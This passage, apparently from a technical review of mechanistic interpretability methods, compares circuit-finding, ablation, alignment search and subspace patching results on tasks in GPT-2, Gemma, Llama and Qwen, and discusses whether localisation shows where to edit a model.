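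*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a successor, a shared task on the same benchmark. In the circuit track, averaging the scores of four methods gave the highest average f on GPT-2's name task, 2.43, against 2.30 for exact patching. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out parts that work against that answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding helpful parts, but it describes the model's behaviour poorly.

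Another entry discarded connections whose score changed sign between samples. It matched or beat the older methods on several tasks when measured by distance from 1, where lower is better. But on Llama's colour questions its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best older method. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best.

In the variable track, adding a nonlinear function while training alignment search raised its scores on Llama's city questions by 9 to 12 points. It raised scores on the colour questions by at most 4 points and did not improve them on the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible nonlinear maps may learn a variable that the model doesn't have, a known problem with probes too.

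*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests relevance patching on the benchmark's circuit track. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a separate benchmark for the next step, in which AI agents explain what the parts of a circuit do.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be faithful on average even if it varies from prompt to prompt or serves every task equally. Li and Subramani tested for both problems on six tasks and five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the top 10% of units, then defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

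| Units and scoring method | Reuse | Extra harm | Specificity | Zero–mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.97 |
| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 0.97 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 0.86 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 0.80 |

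*Reuse* is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. *Extra harm* is the accuracy lost beyond a random control, as a share of normal accuracy. *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's circuit. The last column compares the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation.

Circuits of heads and blocks are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but not consistent. The composition of the circuits explains much of this. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit found with integrated gradients contains about 24 of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks, and removing nearly all of the blocks would harm any task. The roughly two blocks outside the circuit are also too few for a random control of the same size and type, so the figure for extra harm is hard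 to interpret in this model.

The scoring method also greatly affects which units a circuit includes. For the same task, the two scoring methods produced circuits of heads and blocks that shared only 23% of the units found in either circuit. Integrated gradients produced circuits for two different tasks that shared 56%.

Units that recur across prompts may also not determine the answer. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features common to the name task left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A subspace estimated by averaging over prompts could likewise miss what determines the answer.

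Ablating circuits of features did about as much selective damage as ablating circuits of neurons, with an average of 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons. But the autoencoders missed 6% to 53% of the variance in the hidden states, depending on the layer. The experiment held the missed part fixed, so it can't show whether the task also depends on it.

The high correlations between zero and mean ablation show that mostly the same removals do the most harm under both methods. The size of the effect can still differ. For neurons scored with integrated gradients, specificity was 29.4 points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation. These experiments removed whole units, so they are only indirect evidence of how the two methods would compare for a subspace.

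### Patching a subspace and then everything else

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested a subspace for sufficiency instead of necessity. They gave Llama 3 8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. They made a corrupted version by breaking the relation, for example by shuffling the answers in the examples. They then copied different parts of the clean hidden state into the corrupted run at layer 30, near the end of the network, and did the same with Qwen2.5 7B at layer 27.

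| Part copied from the clean run | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Whole state | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Subspace only (73 dimensions in Llama, 45 in Qwen) | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Everything except the subspace | 40.0% | 21.0% |

With the clean prompt, Llama scored 66%, so the subspace restored 79% of the lost accuracy with less than 2% of the dimensions. In a separate test, swapping the subspace to make the model answer according to a different relation succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace estimated from an unrelated task.

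The last row of the table is also close to an ablation. Copying everything except the subspace gives

h(corrupted) + (I − P)(h(clean) − h(corrupted)) = h(clean) − Ph(clean) + Ph(corrupted)

where I leaves a state unchanged. The right-hand side is the clean state after a resampled ablation of the subspace. It isn't quite the same experiment as ablating the clean run, because the other tokens still hold their corrupted states. But with so few layers left, the result is fairly good evidence that the clean answer needs the subspace at this point.

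It's less clear what the subspace contains. Tang and colleagues interpret it as the inferred relation, but they estimated it by relating hidden states just before the end of the network to the output vectors of the correct answers. The clean and corrupted prompts have the same correct answer, so the patch may carry the answer "Paris" rather than the rule "name the capital". Their swaps changed the relation but kept the same entity, so the results of those swaps can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would copy the subspace from a question about France into one about Japan. The model should answer "Tokyo" if the subspace holds the rule and "Paris" if it holds the answer.

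The finding that the dimensions outside the subspace restore nothing depends on the set-up. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change that the examples cause in the hidden state and added part of it to a run without examples. Adding the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example and 58% with twelve. Adding the part inside the subspace gave about 66% with twelve examples, and the full model scored 75%.

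### Whether localisation shows where to edit

Researchers often check a localisation by editing the part they found and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue that a successful edit is weak support for the localisation. By itself, it doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other place would be better. They found that causal localisation did not predict where editing a fact works best.

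An edit may overwrite a fact at a layer that plays little part in retrieving it, as long as later layers use the new version. In the same way, the sorting office can correct the address on a parcel even though someone wrote it at home.

Researchers have continued to use localisation to choose which parts of a model to change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes the "locate-then-update" approach, which finds the important parts of a model and then trains them. Its subtitle mentions the pitfalls of static localisation in this setting. One plausible pitfall is that training changes the network, so a circuit found beforehand may no longer be the right one to train halfway through.

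Li and Subramani's results suggest that editing a block used by many tasks may affect all of them. They note that this problem applies less directly to interventions on directions in the hidden state. But a direction whose removal stops a behaviour isn't necessarily the best place to change that behaviour by training.

### One task through three methods

Methods can give different results without any of them being wrong, as happens with the colour questions given to Gemma 2 2B. Each question states an object's colour and asks the model to pick it from four lettered options.

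*Attribution patching of connections* suggests that the computation is concentrated. Circuits found with integrated gradients scored 0.06, close to the full model, while random circuits scored 0.68.

*Ablating heads and blocks* suggests that the computation is spread across many components and shared between tasks. Li and Subramani's circuit for this task includes about 23 of the 26 feed-forward blocks. In this model, removing a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task no more, on average, than removing another task's circuit.

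*Alignment search* finds a narrow subspace. Mueller and colleagues tested whether the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. For example, one question has options A to D and the right answer is D, while another has options P to S and the right answer is Q, the second option. Swapping the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, while swapping in the letter should make it answer Q. For position swaps, alignment search produced the predicted output 77% of the time on average and 93% at the best layer, compared with 51% and 65% for sparse autoencoder features.

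All three results can be true together. Many tasks can use the same feed-forward blocks but different connections between them and different directions in their outputs. Removing a whole block then harms all of them, even though only a few connections and directions matter for the task being studied.

Subspace ablation could also directly test whether the model needs the position. If it does, removing the position subspace before the model looks up the letter should reduce accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing among the four options. Removing it after the lookup should have little effect on accuracy. The trajectory could show where the model stops needing the position.

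### Which comparisons share a model and task

| Comparison | Same model? | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods within the benchmark | Yes, but the slowest methods ran only on the smaller models | Yes |
| The benchmark and Li and Subramani | Only Gemma 2 2B | Names, colours and easy science questions, with different numbers of prompts |
| The benchmark and Tang and colleagues | No, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B | No |
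| The benchmark and earlier work on backup heads and the subspace illusion | Yes, GPT-2 Small | Yes, names |
| Jiang's probes, ablations and patching | Yes, for the pretrained Mamba | Yes, parity and brackets |
| Saha and colleagues' subspace ablations and the benchmark | No | No |

The name task in GPT-2 Small would be the easiest place to compare subspace ablation with trajectories to other methods. Researchers have already applied exact patching, attribution and alignment search to this task, and they know which backup heads take over when the main ones are missing.
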